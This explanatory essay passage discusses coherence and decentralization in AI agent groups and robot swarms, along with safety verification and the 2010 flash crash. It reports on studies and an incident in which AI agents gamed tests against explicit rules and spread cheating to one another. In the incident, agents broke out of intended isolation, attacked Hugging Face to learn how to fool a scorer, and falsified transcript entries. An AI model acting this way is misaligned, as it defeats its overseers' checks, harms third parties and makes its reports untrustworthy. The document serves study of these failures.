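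The proof starts with any two sets of circumstances in the simple model. By the first condition, each corresponds to some set of circumstances in the detailed model. The components follow the same rules in both, so they respond in the same way to the same inputs. Because the summary loses nothing, the group also responds in the same way to the same summarized inputs. This holds for any two sets of circumstances, so the group's response to given summarized inputs never changes, and the group isn't a non-trivial agent.

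The three programs that restart each other meet the third condition, and a fleet of Herberts would too. If the group's description is complete, the proposition implies that such machines cannot form a group that revises its way of responding, however much they interact.

That proviso is hard to meet in practice, because people use simple descriptions of groups to leave out detail. Suppose a gate has a fixed rule to open when more than 10 people are waiting, and a report records any queue under 20 as "short". If short queues grow from about 5 people to about 15, the gate will start opening for them, and anyone reading the report would think the gate had adapted.

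An ant colony choosing between two branches of a bridge can be described in two ways. A complete description includes the scent at every point, and in that description the colony is a large fixed mechanism. A simpler one includes only the lengths of the two branches before the experiment starts and the branch the colony ends up using. The proof fails at the same step for this simpler model, because it requires the model to keep everything the components respond to, and this one leaves out the scent. The colony usually chooses whichever branch someone has made shorter, so in the simpler description it looks very much like an agent that wants the shorter path, though only for changes made before a trail has formed. Both descriptions are correct, and most people who wanted to predict a colony would use the simpler one.

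The third condition exempts components that learn, including the actor and the critic. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another example, in which three simulated agents with no central controller learned to push a box past obstacles to a target for a shared reward. The researchers measured how much each agent's actions depended on the states of the others, and found that some agents influenced the group more than the rest. Nobody had designed this ranking, so a designer who started with three equal agents could end up with something close to a leader. In some runs one agent led throughout, and in others the lead passed to whichever agent was best placed for the next stage, such as turning the box. The ranking also changed when the target, the obstacles or the networks' random starting values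 changed.

Selection from outside can get around the third condition more slowly, as long as the model includes whatever does the selecting, such as the engineer who culled the light-seeking robots every night. Evolution may eventually change the fixed reflexes that army ants follow in a mill, but not in time to help the ants already in it.

More fundamentally, Proposition 16 doesn't separate reactive systems from deliberative ones, which is the distinction the first view relies on, so it supports that view less than it seems to. Its test is only whether a component's rule changes, and a planning program can also follow a fixed rule. If the description of its surroundings counts as an input, everything the program does differently in a new situation comes from a new input, so by this definition it is trivial too. The same is true of a unit with a memory when the model treats the memory as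 an input. Groups of language-model agents whose networks stay fixed during a task could be classified either way, depending on whether the model of the group includes their notes and messages.

Jørgensen and colleagues offer their theorem as a first example of one that rules out agency at a higher level, and say that the field needs a more complete theory. For now, the theorem may be most useful as a checklist for groups of simple machines: whether any of them learns, whether anyone outside is selecting among them, and what the usual description of the group leaves out.

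## How steadily AI agents pursue goals, alone and in groups

The behaviour of agents built on language models is relevant to coherence, or how far an agent's actions serve the same ends over a long task and from one attempt to another. It is also relevant to decentralization, because developers now run thousands of these agents side by side. Unlike reactive controllers, though, these agents can remember and predict, so their behaviour is not evidence about whether reactive control is safe.

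### Bias and variance

An AI system may fail in the same way every time, as it would if it were pursuing a goal its makers never intended. Or it may fail differently each time, in ways that serve no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure the mixture. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance measures how widely its separate answers scatter around that average:

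$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 as the mistakes cancel out on average.

One version of the measure, based on the Brier score, represents each answer to a four-option question as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The error is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and those for the correct answer. A wrong choice is off by 1 in two places, so its error is 2. If a model always picks the same wrong option, all of that error is bias.

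Now take a model that is right 70% of the time and picks each wrong option 10% of the time. Its average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Its average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which differs from (1, 0, 0, 0) by 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.12. The remaining 0.48 is variance, so the model's errors are 80% incoherent. Averaging several independent attempts leaves the bias alone and divides the variance by the number of attempts:

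| Answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 70% of the time, one attempt | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| The same model, 4 attempts averaged | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 50% |
| The same model, 16 attempts averaged | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 20% |

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by asking OpenAI's o4-mini a set of hard science questions, each 320 times. As they averaged more attempts, up to 32, the variance fell in proportion and the bias did not change. A group that pools its members' answers can therefore be steadier than any one member, but it will make any mistake they share just as consistently. Averaging is also much harder for actions than for answers, because an agent usually can't undo what it has done in the world and try again.

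### Longer tasks and larger models

The experiments covered science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and AI safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Most used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models. In all these settings, errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. When asked the same question about being disconnected repeatedly, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though Hägele and colleagues chose that example because it was among the most variable.

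A harder question usually takes longer reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts were much more incoherent than the shorter half, but about as accurate. But allowing the models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may therefore be more a sign of a model's difficulty than its cause.

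Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The effect of size was clearer in small networks trained to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Making these networks larger reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

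Hägele and colleagues concluded that capable AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They made an exception for cases where developers reward the wrong thing during training. A more capable model will then pursue that wrong thing more accurately. Its variance and its departures from the training objective will both shrink, leaving the developers' mistake as the main source of error.

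### Whether the measure captures coherence

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that "incoherence" in this sense has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent, while a model that almost never fails counts as highly incoherent if its few failures are scattered. The measure is therefore a poor guide to how well the second model pursues its goals the rest of the time. RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that nobody could extrapolate from such results to superintelligent AI.

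In reply, Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's last author, apologized for a hasty blog post about the paper but defended the paper itself. He pointed out that the measure describes what failures look like, not how often they happen. He would also much prefer a model with scattered failures, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary across copies and over time. On model size, he counted two of three settings as showing that more intelligent systems are more incoherent. One was the small imitation networks, and the other was a survey in which eleven people ranked animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence or by coherence. Neither is much evidence about large models at work.

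Another of the paper's authors, commenting under RobertM's post, made a more useful concession. The paper measures whether errors are consistent across separate attempts, but not within a single attempt. An agent could settle on a different wrong goal in each attempt and then pursue it doggedly for days. The measure would record high variance even though the agent acted coherently within each attempt.

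Rare misbehaviour also counts as noise under this measure. Suppose a model makes only one kind of mistake on a question, with probability *p*. Its error is 2*p* and its squared bias is 2*p*², so its incoherence is 1 − *p*. A model that took the same harmful action in one run out of ten would therefore score 90% incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a model scheming against its developers would show up as bias, since it would consistently bring about something they didn't want. That is true of a model that schemes almost every time, but one that schemed only occasionally would score as highly incoherent.

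*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one, which can justify only a few. If so, answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering them. Hägele and colleagues did not test the mechanism, so this explanation remains possible.

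The models were also early ones. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, and a year later OpenAI was running agents that worked on a single task for several days. The link between length and inconsistency is the paper's best-supported result, but we can't infer from it how agents that work for days behave.

### One sentence in the instructions

An agent's failures may also depend on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of visible tests, but one test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent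 counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that input.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, even though the record was empty and no agent could have learned from a teammate.

Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the team instructions rather than to being in a team. The sentence said that the system would label a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty record when Vaid removed it from the team instructions. Simply describing how the check worked was enough to make many agents try to pass the check instead of doing the task.

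### How cheating spread

Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

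Vaid suggests two explanations, and the evidence supports both. First, agents may have taken the word "accepted" as permission. Telling them that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, though most agents still copied. Second, a cheat shows agents how to pass a test that every honest program fails, which is useful whatever the label. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

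Warnings worked best when they came early. When the cheat was unlabelled in the record, an honest agent's message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating to 20%, but 82% cheated after the same warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

The habit also lasted beyond the problem that started it. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. So the habit depended mostly on the running conversation, and the notes passed on little of it.

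In Hägele and colleagues' terms, the presence of other agents made an inconsistent failure consistent, although neither the model's weights nor the rule had changed. If the model either cheats or doesn't, with the same probability on every problem, its errors are 93% incoherent at a cheating rate of 7% and 6% incoherent at a rate of 94%.

This also limits what a group can gain by pooling its answers, because averaging removes variance only if the attempts are independent. If *V* is the variance of one attempt and *ρ* is the correlation between any two, the average of *E* attempts has variance

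$$V\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{E}\right).$$

For the model that was right 70% of the time, *V* was 0.48, and averaging 16 independent attempts reduced it to 0.03. If copying between attempts raised *ρ* to 0.5, averaging 16 would reduce *V* only to about 0.26, and more attempts could not bring it below 0.24.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and nothing was labelled. Among the remaining agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents issued warnings, the final figure was 12% instead of 30%.

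The cheating reinforced itself, as an ant trail does. No agent was trying to make cheating common, and none could see more than a small part of the network. But this result comes from only one of the two programming problems that Vaid used in the networks. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule (counting each agent once per round). Honest failure can also push agents towards cheating. After seeing six honest teammates fail, 14% of agents cheated, while none did when the record was empty.

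Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a program with one bad test. The agents also had no joint project. Each was trying to pass its own test, and they shared a direction only because they copied one another.

### An attack that nobody assigned

In July 2026, agents did form a joint project during an incident at OpenAI. The main public account of how they organized themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its staff worked on the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

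OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which means many agents had an impossible task. About 95% of the agents that became involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

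OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. On July 8, one that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that it could not solve its task and used an unsanctioned channel to ask any other agents for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By July 13, about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

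The agents wanted a general way to make the automatic scorer pass them on impossible tasks. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their assignments, would show how the scorer worked. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) notes that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave for joining.

### Coordinators, assignments and vetoes

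About ten hours after opening the channel, PHASEONE10841 came across an agent with the same task and a much larger computation budget for its run. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to this successor, which reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything". The successor divided the problem into several lines of work and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of which delegated in turn. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the successor.

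It never ran the whole group. METR estimates that it sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. The attack on Hugging Face had different leaders, which assigned agents to separate "lanes". The leader had changed similarly in some runs of Chen and colleagues' box-pushing experiment.

The agents also developed rules for sharing work. Some resources had an "owner", and an agent could post a "hold" to stop others from touching something or a "veto" to block a proposal. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but did not restore it right away, because only the owner was supposed to. It looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the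 teammate and left the teammate in charge of the file.

Other cases went worse. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes on a risky proposal, received none and proceeded. Another found that somebody had ignored its hold and changed its work, and rushed to undo the change. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several adopted a way to prove who had written a message, but at least one acted on a message that used this method before checking it.

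The same convention could arise more than once. One agent proposed a new way of addressing replies, but no other agent adopted it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time it spread.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments could end the run of the agent performing them or make it fail its task, while the results would help only the others. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent to keep its promise, arguing that the agent's score was already lost and the result could save hundreds of others. After another agent tried a dangerous experiment on itself and never reported back, the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

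Many volunteers had little to lose, so this may not have been loyalty. They believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because of something they had already seen. One with a very large budget left hesitated, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents with more at stake sometimes declined. The agent that first thought of one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it, decided the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit, and dismantled it minutes before submitting.

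Self-interest doesn't fully explain the agents' cooperation, because they regularly shared discoveries that could not help with their own tasks. METR also didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain this behavior, but METR did not investigate that possibility.

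Most of the agents that joined the attack were not following orders either. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and only 25 mentioned an assignment. METR did not check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, two-thirds of these agents wanted the kind of resource that Bostrom expected agents with almost any final goal to seek.

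The group rarely restrained its members. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one overrode its doubts with the reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked whether it could email a stranger to request access to data. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

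### How the effort ended

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because of something outside their control. All eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that morning. Activity fell sharply, and on July 13 Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

The evidence can't show that removing the coordinators broke up the group, because many ordinary members disappeared at the same time and the attack had not produced what the agents were looking for. On July 13 another agent was already coordinating those still running, so the role did not depend on any particular agent.

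During the period METR studied, the agents never achieved their main aim of finding a general way to fool the scorer. Within hours of opening the channel, they had found answers that would have earned full marks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past that check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

METR thinks the group reached some intermediate milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but finds it hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which may have made the group look better organized than it was.

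### Why separation failed

The incident is strong evidence that running agents separately does not by itself prevent them from pursuing a goal together. OpenAI had given each agent its own task and workspace and had appointed no leader. Drexler's argument that a component cannot pass on information it never received still holds, but these agents could look for ways to reach each other, and OpenAI had not isolated them as it intended. A fleet of Herberts would have stayed separate there, because none of them had rules that would lead it to look for the others or interpret a message.

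Nearly all the agents were copies of one model facing the same kind of test, and many had the same reason to want to beat the scorer. Their aim did not emerge from the group, as an ant colony's preference for the shorter bridge does. They were more like ants carrying a load through a maze, each of which already pulls towards the nest. The group added persistence, because an agent with a larger budget continued PHASEONE10841's project and the shared record outlasted the agents that wrote it.

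Agents with different makers or conflicting aims might behave differently. They might trade with or obstruct one another, or never find enough in common to start working together. The agents in July could also rely on near-identical copies to understand very terse messages, which less similar agents might not understand.

Hägele and colleagues' forecast of scattered, accident-like failures fits the incident poorly, because hundreds of agents worked steadily for several days towards something that OpenAI did not want. But the agents were pursuing a passing score, and training that rewards passing scores may well teach a model to pursue them. The incident would then be the exception that Hägele and colleagues allowed for, in which developers reward the wrong thing and the model gets good at pursuing it. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so this is only a plausible reading.

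An observer could have predicted much of what the group did by treating it as one agent trying to fool the scorer, though nobody has run the interventions required by Jørgensen and colleagues' test for a collective agent. The group was still decentralized by the usual definition, since no agent knew everything that was going on or decided for all the rest. But it had acquired coordinators, chains of delegation and rules about who could stop whom. Bryson found that robot designers kept putting hierarchy back into systems that had started without it, but here the agents added it themselves within a day.

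## Whether decentralized systems can be predicted and audited

METR could describe the hierarchy among the July agents only because the agents had written to each other and OpenAI still had the records. Testing one agent at a time would probably not have revealed the hierarchy. Decentralization generally makes the parts of a system easier to test but makes it harder to predict what they will do together. Investigators may still be able to reconstruct an event that nobody could have predicted, but that depends mostly on what records exist.

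### Testing one layer at a time

Brooks got Allen's bottom layer working on the real robot before he added the next one. When a new fault then appeared, he had good reason to suspect the new layer or its connections. The method has limits, since Hartley and Pipitone found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, but with it the engineer doesn't have to understand the whole robot at once.

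Harper and Winfield argue in *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control* that behaviour-based designs could suit aircraft and nuclear power stations. They compared several behaviour-based architectures by how easily someone could trace a wrong movement to its cause and how far a fault could spread, and preferred the one Connell developed for the robot Herbert. Many modules in his architecture need no memory, so an engineer could build them from simple logic chips, which have fewer ways to fail than a microprocessor. Harper and Winfield had not yet built such hardware.

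A layered robot like Allen can also keep working if its top layer stops sending commands. But a module that fails by sending commands constantly would suppress everything below it.

### Proving that a layered robot reaches its goal

Brooks said in the 1990s that nobody had produced a decent mathematical analysis of his ideas. Harper and Winfield tried to supply one using Lyapunov functions, which engineers have long used to prove that a machine settles at its goal. A Lyapunov function *V* assigns each state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If *V* keeps falling wherever the machine starts, the machine ends up at the goal, as a ball ends up at the bottom of a bowl.

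A moving robot often can't meet this condition. Its motors control its acceleration, so if it is rolling away from the goal, *V* goes on rising until the robot has slowed down and turned round. Harper and Winfield therefore allow *V* to rise for a while, provided that the rise is slowing. If *V* starts at $V_0$, rises no faster than *v*, and that rate falls by at least *a* every second, then *V* never exceeds

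$$V_{\max}=V_0+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

This has the same form as the formula for a car's braking distance. With $V_0=10$, *v* = 4 and *a* = 2, *V* peaks within two seconds at no more than 14, then falls.

The result suits subsumption because a module needs to act only while *V* is not falling. Otherwise, the layers below are already moving the robot towards the module's goal, so the module can leave them in control.

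Modules still disturb each other, and Harper and Winfield have two remedies. The first is to give higher priority to modules that act less often. If a module active 10% of the time overrides one active 60% of the time, the more active module loses about a tenth of its activity. If the priority were reversed, the less active module would lose about six-tenths of its activity. The second remedy is to add "protection" modules, which step in when the robot is about to leave the region where a lower module's proof applies.

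They tested the method on a simulated aircraft that had to fly straight and level at 67 metres per second. From various starting positions, the aircraft came close to this goal and stayed there, but interference between modules kept it from settling exactly on it, and its speed fluctuated irregularly.

This falls well short of proving that the aircraft is safe. The design procedure checks stability only at grid points, so Harper and Winfield concede that stability is "not strictly proven". They assumed that the aircraft's controls respond instantly. Most importantly, they proved only that the aircraft does its job, which engineers call liveness. Safety, in the sense of avoiding every known hazard, needs a separate proof, which they left for later work. They also avoided machine learning because it makes safety hard to argue for, so their method doesn't cover the trained networks that most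 concern AI safety researchers.

### How a behaviour tree protects a battery

Behaviour trees, which roboticists adopted from computer games, come closer to a safety guarantee. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) explains that in an ordinary state machine, each state specifies which states can follow it. A machine with 50 states can therefore have 2,500 links, and adding a state may mean revising many of them. In a behaviour tree, each module only reports whether it has succeeded, has failed or is still running. A "sequence" moves to its next module when the current one succeeds, and a "fallback" does so when the current one fails. The robot repeats these checks from the top of the tree many times a second.

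The tree also shows the reason for each action. In one example, an operator can read up the branch to see that a robot is driving towards an object to get near it, so that the robot can grip it and bring it to its destination. Herbert contained no such statement of purpose.

*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) gives an example of a sequence of two modules. The first guarantees the robot's power supply, and the second does everything else. The battery holds 100 units of charge, and the robot is never more than 100 units of distance from its charger. Driving one unit towards the charger uses 0.1 units of charge. Whenever the charge falls to 20 or below, the first module takes over, drives the robot to the charger and charges it fully.

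Suppose the second module always changes the charge by less than 5 in one step. The charge is then still above 15 when the first module takes over. The longest possible trip home uses 10, so the robot arrives with more than 5 left. The proof requires nothing else of the second module, which could play a ball game or run a program that nobody understands. In *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, Sprague and Ögren (2018) use the same idea to combine a learned controller with a safety module and a slower, reliable controller. If the learned controller takes too long, the reliable one completes the task.

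The guarantee holds only if the sensors are right, the drive home always works, and the robot stays within range. If someone carried the robot 160 units away, a charge of 15 would not get it back. The book calls the assumption that every basic action succeeds within a fixed time "fairly strong", since robots often fumble when they grasp things.

A designer could put "stop when the operator presses the button" at the start of a sequence in the same way. The proof would then hold only if no other module could disable the button. The corridor robot that learned to pull out a plug would violate that condition.

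The book also shows that a simple form of subsumption, in which the highest-priority active controller takes over, is a special case of a behaviour tree. But these guarantees come more from the order of priority than from decentralization. Every check starts at the top of the tree and one fixed ranking settles all conflicts, so a robot with a behaviour tree can be reactive but is less decentralized than Herbert.

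### Safe parts that get in each other's way

Two modules that each work alone can fail when combined. If one module turns a robot back two metres from a cliff and another sends it to a charger one metre from the edge, the robot will shuttle back and forth until its battery runs out. Engineers call this chattering. To exclude it, Sprague and Ögren require that the reliable controller can reach its goal without triggering the safety module. Someone has to check this for each pair of modules that might conflict. Modules that run at the same time must meet further conditions, as *Handling Concurrency in Behavior Trees* (2021) explains, because some ways of coordinating them can switch off parts of the tree.

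Conflicts between robots can be harder to find. Suppose delivery robots meet at a crossroads, and each gives way to any robot on its right. With two or three robots, at least one has no robot on its right, so it goes and the others follow. If four arrive at once, each waits for the one on its right, and none moves. The rule prevents collisions in every case, but a team that tested it with up to three robots would never see the deadlock.

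Testing every case soon becomes impractical as robots are added. If each robot can be in any of 10 states, two robots have 100 joint states and 20 have 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 3,200 years to check all 10²⁰.

This count makes the problem look worse than it often is. If the robots are identical and it doesn't matter which one is in which state, an engineer need only keep track of how many are in each:

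| Robots | Joint states | Joint states if the robots are interchangeable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 55 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2,002 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 92,378 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10,015,005 |

A computer can easily check ten million states. When there are too many states to list, a program can often describe them with a compact formula instead. *Parametric Verification* (2019) notes that such methods can efficiently check some models with more than 10²⁰ states. They work well when the model is regular enough for the formulas to stay small.

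However, interchangeability is a strong assumption for real robots, since at the crossroads it matters which robot is on whose right. A robot's position alone may also take far more than 10 values.

### Why no program can check every swarm

A manufacturer may want to know whether a rule is safe for a swarm of any size, since customers will buy different numbers of robots. In "Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems" (1986), Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no general method can answer this kind of question for every design. Apt recalls the work in *Two three pages papers* (2012).

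The proof works by making a swarm act as a computer. For any computer program, robots can be designed so that each one stores a single cell of the program's memory. A swarm of *n* robots can then run the program for as long as it needs no more than *n* cells. If the program finishes, a robot raises a flag. If the program runs out of cells, the swarm stops without raising one. A program that finishes uses only a limited amount of memory, so some swarm is big enough to raise the flag. The statement "no swarm of any size ever raises the flag" is therefore true exactly when the program never finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it finishes, so no method can determine for every robot design whether a swarm of some size will raise the flag.

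The result rules out only a single method that works for all designs. A swarm of fixed size has a finite number of states, so a computer could in principle check it. Someone might also still prove that a particular design is safe at every size.

Researchers therefore look for restricted classes of design that a verification method can handle. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists the main approaches, which include replacing the group with a simpler model and finding a "cutoff", a group size for which checking all groups up to that size is enough to verify larger ones. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (2017) gives cutoffs for groups whose members can make certain moves only if some other member, or every other member, is in a suitable state.

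Robots in a ring that pass a token in one direction are another such class. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (2013) reports a cutoff of 2*k* for properties that concern *k* robots at a time and don't depend on counting exact steps. For "no two robots are ever in the doorway together", *k* is 2, so checking rings of up to four robots is enough. But the paper also proves that the problem is undecidable for some other ways of connecting the robots. Checking safety is also undecidable for networks whose members each have several clocks, according to *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014).

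Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) applied this kind of reasoning to swarms in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, which gives a procedure for determining whether a property appears in every sufficiently large swarm of a certain class. They demonstrated it on the beta algorithm, a rule meant to keep robots with short-range radios connected.

Without a known cutoff, tests on small groups can be badly misleading. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example in which, in effect, one machine repeats a three-step routine while the others repeat a five-step routine. All of them advance together, and one of the five-step machines drops out at each move. A fault occurs only if the three-step machine and the remaining five-step machines reach the last steps of their routines at the same moment.

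The lone machine is at its last step after 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 moves, and the others after 4, 9 and 14. They first reach their last steps together after 14 moves, by which time 14 machines have dropped out. The fault therefore needs 16 machines: those 14, one more still running the longer routine, and the lone machine. Every test with 15 or fewer machines would pass. For routines of 11 and 13 steps, the fault first appears with 144 machines. The researchers built this example to show how large a cutoff can be, so it isn't evidence that real swarms often behave this way.

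### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, fast programs in financial markets interacted in a way nobody foresaw. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

At 2:32 that afternoon, with traders already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

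High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts at first. They rarely hold large positions for long, so they soon began selling too, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This created a feedback loop, because the selling program responded to volume. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 1,800 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, although nobody new wants to buy. Volume was a misleading signal for the program, much as scent is for ants in a mill. The company sold its 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which took account of price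 and time, had lasted more than five hours.

The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in it for five seconds. The price steadied and then began to recover. The safeguard worked without any model of what the trading programs were doing, so a fairly crude control over the whole system can be useful even when nobody can predict what the system will do.

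The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to pause if prices moved too sharply. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their values shortly before, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. This illustrates Darius and colleagues' point that good behaviour by the parts doesn't ensure that the whole system behaves well.

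The joint report appeared on 30 September 2010, almost five months after a crash that was mostly over in under half an hour. Its explanation was incomplete, and it doesn't mention Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. In April 2015, US authorities charged him with manipulating E-mini prices by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

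The crash isn't a clear test of reactive control, because people made some of the decisions that day and some of the programs surely used forecasts. It is better evidence that decentralized systems are hard to audit. The investigators had detailed trading records and the power to question the firms, but still took months to produce an account that others later had to revise.

### What the July 2026 audit required

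METR's investigators had less time and different evidence. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, many of them millions of words long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, most of which were fragments of files.

No team of three could read this much, so METR gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. All the agents doing the reading were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that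 had taken part in the incident. METR noticed no deliberate deception by them but wasn't confident that it would have noticed any.

The investigators took a long time to correct some errors. They first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They had only about 285 transcripts for the first two visits, and a larger set later led them to revise and expand much of their report.

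The records were good but incomplete. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that its transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant messages and a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

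METR established fairly well what the agents had done. It could also say a good deal about why, because the transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, which an investigator could not get from an ant colony. It could say much less about what the agents might do next, because the investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also could not run the main model again to test an explanation, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

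### Whether a central controller is easier to inspect

Shakey would have been far easier to audit than the July agents because anyone could print out its plan. But this depended on the plan being readable as well as stored in one place.

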